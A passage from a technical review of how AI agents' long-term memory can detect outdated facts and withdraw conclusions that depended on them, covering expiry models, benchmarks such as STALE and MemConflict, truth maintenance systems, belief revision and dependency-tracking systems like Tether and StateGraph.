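The simplest way to find outdated entries is to give each one a lifetime and flag it when the lifetime ends. If a fact changes at a constant rate, once every *τ* days on average, the chance that an entry of age *t* still holds is

*P*(still holds) = exp(−*t*/*τ*)

If the price of X changes every 90 days on average, the chance that E3 still holds after 60 days is exp(−60/90), or about 0.51.

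A single age limit for the whole knowledge base works badly because facts change at very different rates. With a 30-day limit, 28% of prices like this one would have changed by the time they were flagged. The same limit would also flag facts that change once in ten years on average, although 99% of them would still be true.

The constant rate is a strong assumption too. A supplier that revises its prices on the first day of each quarter also changes them about every 90 days. But a price list from 2 January stays current until the end of March, while one from 30 December is outdated after two days. For such a supplier, checking whether a new quarter has started is a better way to detect outdated prices than checking the entry's age.

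Ranking by recency has a similar weakness, since it doesn't distinguish old facts that have been replaced from old facts that haven't. *TEPA* (2026) reports a comparison on 300 questions from MemoryAgentBench, a test in which later facts directly replace earlier ones. A rule that kept only the last value written for each fact answered 89.0% correctly. Rules that favoured recent entries or dropped old ones scored 51.0% to 58.0%, no better than keeping everything (58.3%).

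### Rechecking at the source

Expiry can only flag E3. To find out whether the price still holds, somebody has to ask the supplier or load the current list. This check pays if

*P*(outdated) × loss from acting on the outdated entry > cost of the check

Suppose that acting on a wrong price costs the hospital €10,000 and a check costs €50. E3 has a probability of about 0.49 of being outdated, so acting on it unchecked has an expected loss of about €4,900, far more than the €50 cost of a check. This comparison applies information value theory, which Ronald Howard published in 1966 and which *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) cites.

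The rule also gives the age at which a check becomes worth its cost. With these figures, the probability that the price has changed must exceed 50/10,000, or 0.5%, which happens after about 11 hours. If a wrong price cost €200, the probability would have to exceed 25%, which takes 26 days. If it cost less than €50, a check would never be worth it. The right lifetime for an entry therefore depends on the decision as well as on the fact, so the same price list can be recent enough for a rough estimate but too old for a contract.

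The calculation assumes that every price change causes the full loss and that the check always gives the right answer. The first assumption overstates the benefit of checking, because X may still be cheaper than the current drug after a small increase. But even if only one change in ten reversed the comparison, the expected loss would be about €490, still well above the cost of the check. The second assumption fails when the source is also out of date, as when a supplier's website still shows last year's prices. Some entries, such as a user's preferences, have no external source to check.

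Agents can't be relied on to recheck evidence unless they are told to. *The Delegation Danger Band* (2026) describes tests of sub-agents, which take over part of a task along with another agent's notes. Small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, could solve about 85% of the tasks from scratch. When the only note they inherited was outdated, their accuracy fell to about 10%. They did well when they also had a current note, which suggests that they compared the two notes instead of solving the task again. Larger models might recheck more often.

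### Intervals that close when a newer fact arrives

When an update does reach the store, there is no need to check the source. The store can give each fact a key made of its subject and property, such as (X, price), and an interval [*a*, *b*) during which the fact is active. A new fact has no end date, so *b* = ∞. When another value with the same key arrives at time *u*, the software sets *b* = *u* for the old value and *a* = *u* for the new one. Retrieval for current questions uses only active facts, and the old value stays in the history. According to Deng and Sinchaisri, the graph-based memory Zep works this way. It uses a model to check whether a new fact contradicts an old one, while other systems compare keys.

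When the keys were right, the method left no superseded value in any of the 1,200 prompts in Deng and Sinchaisri's synthetic test. They then introduced two errors on purpose. In the first, the software fails to recognize a message as a revision and stores it under a new key. In the second, it files the revision under the wrong fact and closes that fact's interval.

| Rate of the error | Prompts with an outdated value, when revisions are missed | Queries whose current value is lost, when revisions are misfiled |
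|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 22.5% |
| 40% | 59.2% | – |

Filing a revision under the wrong entry is worse than missing it, because it removes a correct value and leaves no sign of the removal. If the system misses a revision, both values remain available, so the model may still choose the right one.

Using a language model to assign the keys made the second error, filing a message under the wrong fact, more common. Deng and Sinchaisri compared four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters with a hand-written rule on reworded messages. The models found at least 98.0% of the keys, and the rule found 80.7%. But the rule never filed a message under the wrong fact, while each model misfiled between 13 and 93 messages. With the rule, 78.1% of prompts contained the current value and no value that was outdated or belonged to another person, compared with 56.0% to 64.4% with the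 models. The rule had an advantage because it was written with prior knowledge of the benchmark's six types of fact.

No such list exists for ordinary conversation. On 32 questions from LongMemEval, a public set of long chats, a 7-billion-parameter model assigned keys to the message with the old fact and the message with the new one, but never gave the two messages the same key. Showing it the existing keys helped with only two of the 32 and led it to merge more unrelated facts.

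A model can also edit the store directly, without keys. In one of Murshed's tests on 150 questions, GLM-4.6 compared each new entry with the five most similar stored ones and rewrote or deleted any it classified as obsolete. Retrieval then put the current version first for 95.3% of questions, and GLM-4.6 deleted every version of only 1.3% of the facts. A smaller model wrongly deleted more. When new entries used a short form of a name, the current version came first for only 71.3% of questions, because the old entry with the full name was often not among the five compared.

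Updates that arrive out of order cause another failure. If a letter from February reaches the store after a letter from March, the February price becomes the active one. When Deng and Sinchaisri delivered 30% of their series of updates out of order, the share of clean prompts fell by 13 percentage points. The loss disappeared when they sorted the updates by the date stated in the text instead of the date of arrival.

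Putting dates in the prompt is much less effective than removing outdated entries. With BM25 retrieval over all entries, a model completed 62.9% of messages with the current value. An instruction to use the most recent dated entry raised this to 65.4%, while restricting retrieval to active facts raised it to 84.2%.

Complete memory products still have trouble with changes of this kind. *MemConflict* (2026) is a benchmark of simulated conversations over many sessions, with three types of conflict. In a dynamic conflict, a fact changes over time. In a static conflict, statements about the same fact contradict each other, and in a conditional conflict, each statement applies in a different context. *EMIR²* (2026), which presents a competing memory system, gives results for six existing ones:

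| System | Dynamic | Static | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% |
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% |

Every system answered fewer than half of the questions about changed facts correctly. Average accuracy was 36% on these questions and only 29% on static conflicts, perhaps because the date does not show which claim is correct in a static conflict.

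### Changes that nobody announces

Closing an interval requires a new value for the same fact, but people often mention a change only indirectly. For example, a user says that she cycles to work every day. Months later, she says that she broke her leg yesterday and asks how to recover. She does not mention her commute, but an assistant should infer that she cannot currently cycle to work and should not suggest a cycling route.

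Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, call this an implicit conflict. Let *m*ₒ be an earlier message that supports a belief *v*ₒ(*a*) about some attribute *a* of the user, such as how she commutes, and let *m*ₙ be a later message. The two form an implicit conflict if both of these conditions hold:

1. Given general knowledge *K* about the world, *m*ₙ makes the earlier belief invalid: *m*ₙ ⊨ₖ ¬*v*ₒ(*a*).
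2. No message after *m*ₒ, including *m*ₙ itself, explicitly negates or corrects the belief or marks it as obsolete.

The benchmark has two types of conflict. In type I, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up the utilities in a new apartment in Portland. In type II, the new message changes one attribute, which affects another. For example, a user's broken leg concerns her health but also affects her commute. No stored link connects the two, so the agent has to infer the connection from general knowledge.

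Some of the examples do not meet the first condition. In one type II case, a user who had grown used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by dry heat. The benchmark treats this as proof that the user has left Portland, but the user could be on holiday. A careful agent would flag the old address and ask the user about it instead of declaring it outdated.

STALE contains 400 scenarios. Language models wrote the pairs of messages, starting from a list of 104 user attributes, and human experts reviewed and edited them. Each pair sits in a conversation history of up to 150,000 tokens, most of it about other matters. Three kinds of question follow, 1,200 in all:

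- **Direct.** "Does the user still commute by cycling?"
- **With a false assumption.** "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?" A correct answer rejects the assumption.
- **Applied.** "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?" A correct answer takes the injury into account without a prompt.

A language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders in 95.8% of the cases they checked. The results below come from the paper by Chao and colleagues, except those for Claude Opus 4.6, which come from their project page, *STALE and CUP-Mem*. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems running on GPT-4o-mini.

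| System | Overall | Direct, type I | Direct, type II | False assumption, type I | False assumption, type II | Applied, type I | Applied, type II |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% | 92.0% | 69.0% | 30.0% | 14.0% | 71.0% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.3% | 76.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% | 39.0% | 23.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.3% | 50.5% | 21.0% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 36.5% |
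| GPT-5.4 | 15.7% | 35.0% | 9.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 29.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.7% | 30.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 1.5% |
| LightMem | 17.8% | 52.5% | 21.5% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 23.5% | 7.5% |
| CUPMem | 68.0% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 78.0% | 75.0% | 32.0% | 43.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested without a memory system, noticed 92% of type I changes when asked about them directly, but rejected the old state in only 30% of cases when the question assumed it still held. People who ask for help rarely ask first whether their assumptions are still true, so a check for outdated premises has to run even when nobody requests it.

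The models tested all date from spring 2026 or earlier, and their scores vary widely, so stronger current models may do considerably better. The benchmark also covers only one change per history, whereas real circumstances change repeatedly and often gradually.

### Evidence that the system retrieved but did not use

Failure to retrieve the new evidence explained only part of the errors on STALE made by LightMem, the best of the five existing memory systems that Chao and colleagues tested. For 77.5% of direct questions, the 20 entries LightMem retrieved included the new evidence, yet it answered 56.1% of those questions incorrectly. It retrieved the new evidence equally often for questions with a false assumption, and answered 99.0% of those incorrectly. For applied questions, it retrieved the new evidence 67.8% of the time, and 78.6% of those answers were wrong.

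The problem began when LightMem stored the new message and compared it with the three most similar entries, which included the outdated one in 60.5% of cases. It classified only 3.3% of those outdated entries as needing an update, so it revised about 2% of all the entries it should have. Both the old and new versions then remained in the store. For direct questions, the search ranked the old version first 88.2% of the time and the new one first 5.2% of the time.

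In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They sorted errors on STALE and three other memory benchmarks by whether the system had retrieved sufficient evidence. Wrong answers without sufficient evidence made up 47.4% to 66.1% of all samples, and wrong answers despite sufficient evidence only 5.8% to 13.7%. By contrast, the rates above imply that about 58% of LightMem's answers were wrong although the new evidence was present.

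Part of the disagreement probably comes from the definitions. Xiang and colleagues required evidence sufficient for the correct answer, while the LightMem analysis only required the new evidence to appear in the results. The choice of memory system may also matter. But retrieval can't explain all the failures, because the plain models in the table received the full conversation, including both messages of every pair, and most still did badly. They may have overlooked a message in such a long text, or read it but missed its implications. STALE does not distinguish between these two causes.

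### Revising old entries when new ones arrive

CUPMem, a prototype by Chao and colleagues, moves the judgment to the moment of writing. When a new session arrives, a model extracts the changes it implies. The system then collects the stored entries that these changes might affect, in three groups: entries about the same attribute, entries about attributes that a model expects to depend on it, and a limited number from the rest of the store. For each of these entries, a model makes one of four decisions:

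- **Keep** the entry as active.
- Mark it as **stale**, so that it serves only as history.
- **Replace** it with the new value.
- Mark the current value as **unknown**.

The last option suits the case of the broken leg. The agent can infer that the user is probably not cycling, but not whether she now takes the bus or works from home. Marking her commute as unknown keeps the agent from using the old entry by default. If a later question depends on the assumption that she cycles, the system rejects that assumption and answers from the active entries.

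CUPMem, using GPT-4o-mini as its model, scored 68.0% on STALE, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4o-mini when given the conversation directly. Nearly all of CUPMem's lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro came from the questions with a false assumption. On applied questions, it scored 32.0% and 43.0%, compared with Gemini's 71.0% and 55.0%. Marking an entry as outdated evidently stops the agent from accepting it but does not ensure that the agent plans around the change.

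The same team made the STALE benchmark and the CUPMem prototype. CUPMem relies on a fixed list of attributes, although the team drew up that list separately from the one used for the test. A larger gap is that every STALE scenario contains a change, so the test cannot measure how often CUPMem retires an entry that is still true. A system that marked too many entries as outdated would lose few points on this benchmark, even though those errors would matter a great deal in a hospital.

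CUPMem also costs about $0.37 per scenario, compared with $0.02 for LightMem, because it examines old entries whenever new information comes in, even if no one ever asks about them.

### A scan followed by a check

Xiong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, postpone the judgment until an agent needs its memory again. They consider an agent that leaves a team and returns after the other members have carried on working. Its saved travel plan may name a hotel that the team has since replaced. TRACE first removes entries that the records explicitly revoke or replace. It then looks for implicit conflicts in two stages:

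1. A broad scan goes through the events during the absence and proposes any that might change something a saved entry depends on. It aims for high recall and accepts false alarms.
2. A second model call receives each proposed pair of event and entry with their sources, and decides whether the event really invalidates the entry for the present task.

The division limits the compute-intensive comparison to plausible pairs, much like the two-stage detectors for contradictions. It also stops the system from discarding an entry just because a later event concerns the same subject.

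On STALE's type II scenarios, recast as absences and returns, TRACE improved on the best comparison method with all three models:

| Model | Best comparison method | TRACE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 30.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.3% | 88.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731 | 26.9% | 54.4% |

In a separate test with Qwen, removing the two-stage step cut accuracy by about half, to 26.5%. Scores on STALE also depend heavily on the set-up. Gemini 3 Flash reached 70.3% here without TRACE, while the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 46% on the type II questions in the original test. The table is therefore more useful for comparing methods than for measuring progress between models.

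Xiong and colleagues also ran CUPMem with Qwen on 60 of the type II scenarios. It scored 80.6%, compared with 58.9% for TRACE, but used about 2.0 million tokens per scenario, four times as many as TRACE. The methods without a check for implicit conflicts used about 217,000 tokens. CUPMem's higher score, obtained here by a second team, supports revising entries at write time, though the sample was small and came from the same benchmark. TRACE's accuracy fell from 73.3% to 43.3% as the absences grew longer, since the scan had more events to check and more chances to miss one.

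TRACE brought no consistent gain on Memora, a benchmark in which every replacement is explicit in the records. An ordinary store that closes intervals is enough in that case.

Another test by Xiong and colleagues measures the error that STALE leaves out. The agent's saved entries were still valid in half of the cases and outdated in the other half. Restoring every entry brought back all the outdated ones, and starting from an empty memory lost all the valid ones. Depending on the model, TRACE kept 92.6% to 98.3% of the valid information and rejected 98.4% to 99.5% of the invalid information. This difference hardly affected the final answers. With Qwen, an agent that started from an empty memory answered 96.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 94.3% for TRACE, so most of these questions must have been answerable without the saved entries.

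### What to do at the moment of reuse

When an agent is about to act on an entry that may be outdated, it can check an outside source or ask the user, and the two are not interchangeable. A supplier can confirm the price of X, but only the user knows whether she is cycling again. Li, Yao and Zheng (2026), in *Remember, Verify, or Ask?*, tested whether models choose correctly among four actions:

| Action | Example |
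|---|---|
| Store the information permanently | "I always prefer dark mode", when setting up a new workspace |
| Use it only in its original context | "Use APA for this report", when writing an unrelated report |
| Check an outside source | A restaurant is open tonight, when planning a visit next month |
| Ask the user | "Make it like last time", when several earlier documents fit |

The test had 70 items, of which 18 called for a check and 12 for a question. Two people labelled them independently and agreed on 94%. With a prompt that set out five rules for the choice, the models did as follows:

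| Model | Checked when they should (of 18) | Asked when they should (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17 | 1 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 16 | 3 |

All four models recognised the need for a check more reliably than the need for a question, and the same was true with two other prompts. But with so few items, only three of the twelve differences were statistically significant, and none of those involved a Claude model. The rules in the prompt also left out some situations where the human labellers expected a question.

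When Li, Yao and Zheng gave the models the same items with four tools in place of the four labels, accuracy fell. Sonnet's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 52.9%. It selected the checking tool in 10 of the 18 cases that needed it, whereas it had chosen the checking label in 16. Gemma's accuracy fell from 62.9% to 15.7%, and it wrongly wrote the information to permanent memory in almost half of all cases. The two prompts were worded differently, so the tools themselves may not have caused the drop. Still, an evaluation based only on labels could overstate how often a model actually checks information.

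The items were also fairly predictable. Choosing the most common right answer in each of the seven categories would have scored 80%. The benchmark also treats a wrong permanent entry as more harmful than an unnecessary question, but does not measure the harm of either. An operator who wants an agent to choose well between making a permanent entry and asking a question would have to supply the cost of each mistake, as the hospital did with €50 for a check and €10,000 for a wrong price.

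## What else falls when an entry falls

A wrong price does more damage once the agent has drawn conclusions from it. In the hospital example, the agent has stored the conclusion that X is cheaper than the current drug (C2) and the recommendation to switch patients to X (D). If the manufacturer raises the price of X, loading the new price list corrects E3 but leaves C2 and D unchanged. Neither contains the old price, so searching for it will not find them.

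The dependency graph, whose arrows run from premises to conclusions, can be used to find the conclusions that lose support when an entry fails. A conclusion is reachable from a failed premise if a path of arrows leads to it, but it loses support only if no complete set of reasons for it still stands. For example, D is reachable from E2, but losing E2 alone would not affect D while E1 still supports C1. A conclusion can also keep its support if the failure is outside its scope. A one-week surcharge on X makes E3 wrong for that week but does not undermine a recommendation for next year. Often, therefore, only some of the reachable conclusions lose support.

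Current memory systems handle such consequences badly. Jung, Rubinstein and colleagues (2026), in *MEME*, tested six of them on 100 constructed histories that state the dependency rules in plain words. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, describes the two relevant tasks. In a Cascade task, a premise changes and a stated rule gives the new value of a conclusion that depends on it. The hospital's store might hold the rule "if a tablet of X costs more than €2.50, order the current drug". In an Absence task, no rule supplies a new value, so the agent should recognise that it can no longer trust the old one. In the conference version of *MEME*, the systems averaged 2.9% on Cascade and 1.4% on Absence, although they retrieved unchanged facts adequately. Better prompts and less irrelevant text did not close the gap, nor did most stronger models. An agent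 that kept its notes in files and ran on Claude Opus 4.7 closed part of it, at about 70 times the baseline cost.

### Truth maintenance

Computer scientists worked on this problem long before language models. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a component that works alongside a reasoning program and records the program's inferences together with the reasons for them.

Each recorded reason is a justification with two lists of nodes. It is valid if every node on the first list is IN and every node on the second is OUT. A node is IN if it has at least one valid justification, and OUT otherwise. An entry that the agent accepts without further reasons gets a justification whose lists are both empty, so it is always valid.

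The second list handles exceptions. C2 could rest on E3 being IN and on the statement "a newer price list exists" being OUT. When a newer price list arrives, C2 goes OUT, even though nobody has deleted E3. OUT means the store holds no valid reason for a claim, not that it is false.

When a justification fails, the system removes the labels of the nodes that relied on it. It then labels a node IN again only if it has a justification that rests on nodes whose labels are already settled. This order prevents circular support. Suppose E4, the note that X is safe for kidney patients, and E7, the later note that "earlier records confirm" it, list each other as reasons. Once nothing else supports either, the system labels both OUT.

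However, the labels don't reflect the quality of the premises. If the agent enters E4 as a premise, E4 is labeled IN even though no evidence supports it. A person can at least see that D rests on E4, because recorded justifications let us identify the exact assumptions behind any belief, as Doyle had already pointed out in *Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (1977).

### The retraction of E1, step by step

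Suppose the agent enters E1 to E4 as premises and records these justifications:

C1 because of E1
C1 because of E2
C2 because of E3
D because of C1, C2 and E4

The journal now retracts the trial behind E1, so the program removes E1's justification and E1 goes OUT. The first justification for C1 fails, but the second is still valid, so C1 and D stay IN.

That result is wrong, because E2 is a review article that cites only E1. It repeats the trial's finding and adds no evidence of its own. If the store records this, E2 is no longer a premise but has the justification "E2 because of E1", and the outcome changes:

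| Node | Before the retraction | After, with E2 as a separate premise | After, with E2 resting on E1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | IN | OUT | OUT |
| E2 | IN | IN | OUT |
| C1 | IN | IN | OUT |
| C2 | IN | IN | IN |
| E3, E4 | IN | IN | IN |
| D | IN | IN | OUT |

The procedure is the same in both cases, but one missing link determines whether the agent withdraws the recommendation or keeps it. A real review would often pool several trials, so its claim might survive in a weaker form without E1. Two labels can't express that, so the agent would have to mark the claim for recalculation.

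### Sets of assumptions

De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-Based TMS*, replaced the single label with a list of assumption sets. Each set is sufficient for the conclusion and minimal, meaning that the conclusion would no longer follow if any member were missing. With E2 as a separate premise, the sets are:

C1: {E1}, {E2}
D: {E1, E3, E4}, {E2, E3, E4}

When E1 fails, the program ignores every set that contains it. D still has one set left, so it stands. But if E2 depends on E1, C1 has only the set {E1} and D has only {E1, E3, E4}, so both fall. If E2 also depended on the assumption *R*, that the review reported the trial correctly, C1 would gain a second set, {E1, *R*}, but the program would drop it because {E1} is already sufficient.

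An agent can use the sets to work out, without changing any labels, what would happen if an entry failed. The sets also rule out impossible combinations, so if E5 and E6 contradict each other, no set may contain both. But the number of sets can become large. A decision that needs ten conclusions, each with two independent sources, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sets.

### How much to give up

New information can also contradict several beliefs at once, so the agent must choose which to withdraw. The standard theory, called AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), covers three operations: adding a belief, removing one, and adding one while removing whatever conflicts with it. Its guiding principle is minimal change, which means keeping as many old beliefs as possible.

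*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) adapts a textbook example in which minimal change alone does not determine which belief to give up. An agent believes that John was born in Portugal, that Pedro was born in Massaguassú, and that they are compatriots. It then learns that Massaguassú is in Brazil. Giving up any one of the three old beliefs removes the conflict. The theory requires a ranking of beliefs but, as Almeida and Casals point out, gives little guidance on where to get one. Exact revision is also intractable in the worst case, so large systems have to approximate it.

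Minimal change and truth maintenance can give different results when a conclusion loses its support but nothing contradicts it. After the retraction, C1 still doesn't conflict with anything in the store, so a program that only preserved as many consistent beliefs as possible would keep it. A truth maintenance system withdraws it, which is better for a hospital that has to justify its choice of drug. Minimal change is still a sensible rule for conclusions that have support, since withdrawing them means redoing valid work.

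Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, calculate that cost in a small example. An agent keeps track of a piece of software, an audit and a release that requires both. The software is finished with probability 1/2, and independently the audit has a receipt with probability 1/2. A wrong belief about the software or the audit costs 1/4, and a wrong belief about the release costs 1/2. A notice then invalidates the receipt. There are three ways to respond:

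- **Change nothing.** The agent is wrong about the audit half the time and about the release a quarter of the time. The expected loss is 1/2 × 1/4 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4.
- **Reset everything.** The agent treats finished software as unfinished half the time, for an expected loss of 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.
- **Withdraw only the receipt and the release.** The loss is 0.

### Why the failure and the conclusion rarely meet

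In a truth maintenance system, the reasoning program supplies the links. An agent that learns from conversations and documents has nothing to supply them, and a failure at one end of a chain may never appear together with the conclusion at the other end. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for agents that publish software and other products.

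In one of their simulated histories, a user asks the agent to verify a library called grouse v2. It uses a model, aspen v3, whose signing key is onyx v4. All three pass, and the agent stores the verdicts. In session 23 the user mentions that somebody has revoked onyx v4. In session 29 the user asks the agent to publish grouse v2. The stored verdict was true when the agent wrote it, and the revocation does not contradict it, since the two statements have no object in common. The argument then runs as follows:

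1. The notice of a failure names only the root. It mentions onyx v4 and nothing that depends on it.
2. The request names only the end product, grouse v2.
3. The model that answers the request sees only the few records that the system retrieves for it. They include the old verdict on grouse v2 but nothing about onyx v4.
4. Suppose two stores are identical, except that one also records the revocation. If the retrieved records are the same, the model reads the same text in both cases and has no basis for deciding differently.
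5. Publishing is wrong if the key has failed, and holding the library back is wrong if it has not. No single decision is right in both cases.

The model can avoid both errors only by running the check again, which memory was meant to make unnecessary. A more capable model would not help, because the necessary information is missing from what it reads.

The argument's weight depends on how often its third premise holds. When its memory held plain facts, the agent decided 975 cases on an outdated verdict without running a check. In 657 of these, the retrieved records did not mention the failed object, and the agent published 645 of the products. In the other 318, the records did mention it, but the agent still published 199. Most errors therefore fit the argument, but the rest show that models also fail to connect facts they can see. Even when both the model that wrote the memory and the model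 that read it saw the whole store, the agent published 25% of the products with an upstream failure.

### Recording links with the verdict

Wang and colleagues' system, Tether, uses an extra field to record the exact versions a verdict rests on. It fills in this field when the agent reaches the verdict, because the link between the verdict and those versions is usually in view then. By the time a failure arrives, the verdict is no longer in view.

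When a later request comes in, a program follows these links through the whole store. If a chain leads to an object recorded as failed or unsettled, the program presents the verdict as "not established". It does the same if the store lists a newer version of any object in the chain. The model doesn't receive the links, only a verdict that it now has to check. Following the links requires no model call and takes less than a tenth of a millisecond.

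The main test had 720 requests covering 2,903 objects in software, research and manufacturing. Histories, memory and agent all ran on the model gpt-6-luna. The agent had instructions to reuse what memory established and to check only the rest:

| Memory | Objects with an upstream failure that the agent published | Checks per object |
|---|---|---|
| None, check everything | 0% | 1.00 |
| Plain facts | 61.9% | 0.27 |
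| Mem0 | 42.2% | 0.50 |
| A-Mem | 8.9% | 0.86 |
| Graphiti | 8.7% | 0.83 |
| Withdraw every verdict after any failure | 0.3% | 0.83 |
| Tether | 0.3% | 0.63 |

Tether used 37% fewer checks than verifying everything. Of 1,364 objects with an upstream failure, it published 4, compared with 844 for plain facts. A-Mem and Graphiti, two existing memory systems, were fairly safe, mainly because the agent did not rely on them and rechecked most objects. Withdrawing every verdict after any failure was as safe as Tether but took 32% more checks.

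The rate for plain facts depended strongly on the instructions. In a smaller test, it was 40.5% with no rule about reuse and 89.5% when the agent had to trust memory. Tether's rate stayed at or below 0.4% in both conditions.

How the system uses the links also matters. When Wang and colleagues showed the model the upstream records instead of withdrawing the verdict, it published 2.6% of the affected objects. When they saved the withdrawn verdicts permanently in the store, the rate was 2.0%, because later rounds of memory writing treated the withdrawals as observations. Recomputing the withdrawals for each request avoids that error.

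These results come from synthetic histories in which the user states each relation in the message that asks for the verdict. Wang and colleagues also tested a version in which the relation could arrive in a session of its own:

| When the user stated the relation | Links recorded | Objects with an upstream failure that the agent published |
|---|---|---|
| With the verdict | 100% | 0.6% |
| One verification session earlier | 84.0% | 9.4% |
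| Two verification sessions later | 65.8% | 22.1% |

The agent published 1 of 370 affected objects when the whole chain was on record, and 40 of 81 when a link was missing. When the relation came first, the writing model recorded all 274 links whose relation was among the records it had retrieved, and none of the other 52. Seeing only some of the records therefore hides links as well as failures. A-Mem and Graphiti were safer in these conditions, at 2% to 3%, because the agent still checked nearly everything.

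Tether also needs a capable model to write the memory. It published 0.6% of the affected objects with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but 30.1% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. About half of the latter were due to missing links, and half to the model never recording the failure. A test with 24 real security advisories for the programming language Go showed a similar weakness. When the user forwarded an advisory and asked for a new check, the agent published no product with an upstream failure, compared with 62% with plain facts. When the user only mentioned the advisory in passing, the memory often did not record which versions had failed. Tether still published no affected products further downstream, but only because newer versions were on record. Without those records, it published 54%.

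In the main test, the trigger also withdrew 9.6% of the verdicts that were still sound. A new check does not clear the trigger, so the agent has to repeat the check for every later request while both versions remain on record.

### Testing whether a link carries support

Many dependencies are never stated explicitly, as they are in "aspen v3 uses onyx v4". For example, an agent notes that a user is free on Friday afternoon and concludes that a 3 pm meeting is possible. If the user later mentions a flight that afternoon, both the note and the conclusion are in doubt. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents StateGraph, which tries to recover these unstated dependencies from the history.

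StateGraph collects pairs of entries that may be linked, using clues such as a shared task, a tool call that used one entry to produce the other, or words like "because". A language model then decides which entry in each pair is the premise and which is the conclusion, and whether the conclusion would still hold if the premise no longer did and all other evidence stayed the same.

- If the conclusion would fail, the link is **strict**.
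- If the premise contributes but the conclusion would survive or become undetermined, the link is **weak**.
- If the premise makes no difference, there is **no link**, however similar the topics are.

When a premise fails, StateGraph searches for alternative support before withdrawing anything. The support must be current, apply to the same circumstances and be sufficient by itself. It can't come from the failed path or the conclusion. If the search finds such support, the conclusion stays current. Otherwise, a conclusion with a strict link becomes stale or needs recalculation, while one with a weak link becomes uncertain. The counterfactual test uses the evidence available when the system adds the link, but this later search can also find support that arrived afterwards.

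For E1 and C1, the answer depends on whether the model detects that E2 cites only E1. If it treats E2 as an independent source, it will rate the link from E1 to C1 as weak and keep C1 after the retraction. StateGraph's instructions include a warning that repetition does not prove independence, but the warning is of little use if the store does not contain the review's references.

In one test case, an order gives the address 12 Elm Street, the courier label uses that address, a delivery estimate uses the label's route, and an email with the estimate is waiting to go out. When the customer changes the address, StateGraph withdraws the label, the estimate and the email in turn. It keeps the note about a gift message, which belongs to the same order but does not depend on the address.

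Across the 40 cases with downstream effects, StateGraph reached an F1 of 79.5% in identifying the conclusions that should fall. CUPMem, the prototype described under outdated evidence, reached 64.3% in the team's own reimplementation. The gap grew from 6.9 points for conclusions one step away to 26.0 points for chains of three or more. Removing parts of StateGraph had these effects:

| Version | F1 | Valid conclusions wrongly withdrawn | Failed conclusions kept |
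|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 79.5% | 5.2% | 10.8% |
| No counterfactual test | 65.9% | 19.0% | 13.0% |
| No search for alternative support | 68.2% | 21.0% | 10.0% |
| Every reached conclusion marked stale | 62.8% | 25.0% | 9.5% |
| Links not followed beyond the changed entry | 45.6% | 7.0% | 58.0% |

Withdrawing every conclusion reachable from a fallen entry catches hardly any more failures than the complete system, but discards almost five times as many valid conclusions. This supports distinguishing reachable conclusions from those that lose support.

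The evidence is weak, however. The benchmark has only 50 cases, all constructed for it, and Wang and colleagues ran no significance tests. They did not keep records of how many times they ran each configuration or how many cases two people had labelled. For the same reason, they left out their results on whether the agent then took the right action. The same model proposed the links, tested them and searched for alternative support, so an error at one stage could easily recur at the next.

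Surprisingly, StateGraph withdrew 89% of the failed conclusions even though its search for candidates found only 62.5% of the true links. According to the paper, links to conclusions that stay valid count toward the 62.5% but not the 89%. That may explain the difference, but it is hard to check without the run records. People also found it hard to classify dependencies. Their agreement on the type of dependency was 0.56 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

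### What following the links adds when they are correct

PACMI passes changes of status along links that somebody has already supplied. When new evidence supersedes an entry, a claim that the entry supports moves to "needs verification", and a decision that used the claim moves to "historical only". If several paths reach the same node, the node takes the state furthest from active, so "historical only" overrides "needs verification".

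PACMI does not search for alternative support. If the store listed E1 and E2 as supports for C1 and E1 failed, PACMI would move C1 to "needs verification" even if E2 were fully independent of E1. This error is mild because a check could restore C1. Wang and colleagues could not measure how often such errors occur because every downstream entry in their benchmark was supposed to change.

The benchmark's annotations also gave PACMI all the links. Its perfect score for finding affected entries therefore confirms that the program follows links correctly, but does not show that an agent could find the links itself. Switching off propagation raised the number of wrong answers from 3 to 11 out of 300, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.057). Each case had only six older entries, and PACMI showed the model the new evidence for 98.7% of questions. The model could thus often work out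 the consequences itself, unlike in Tether's tests, where it usually could not see the failure.

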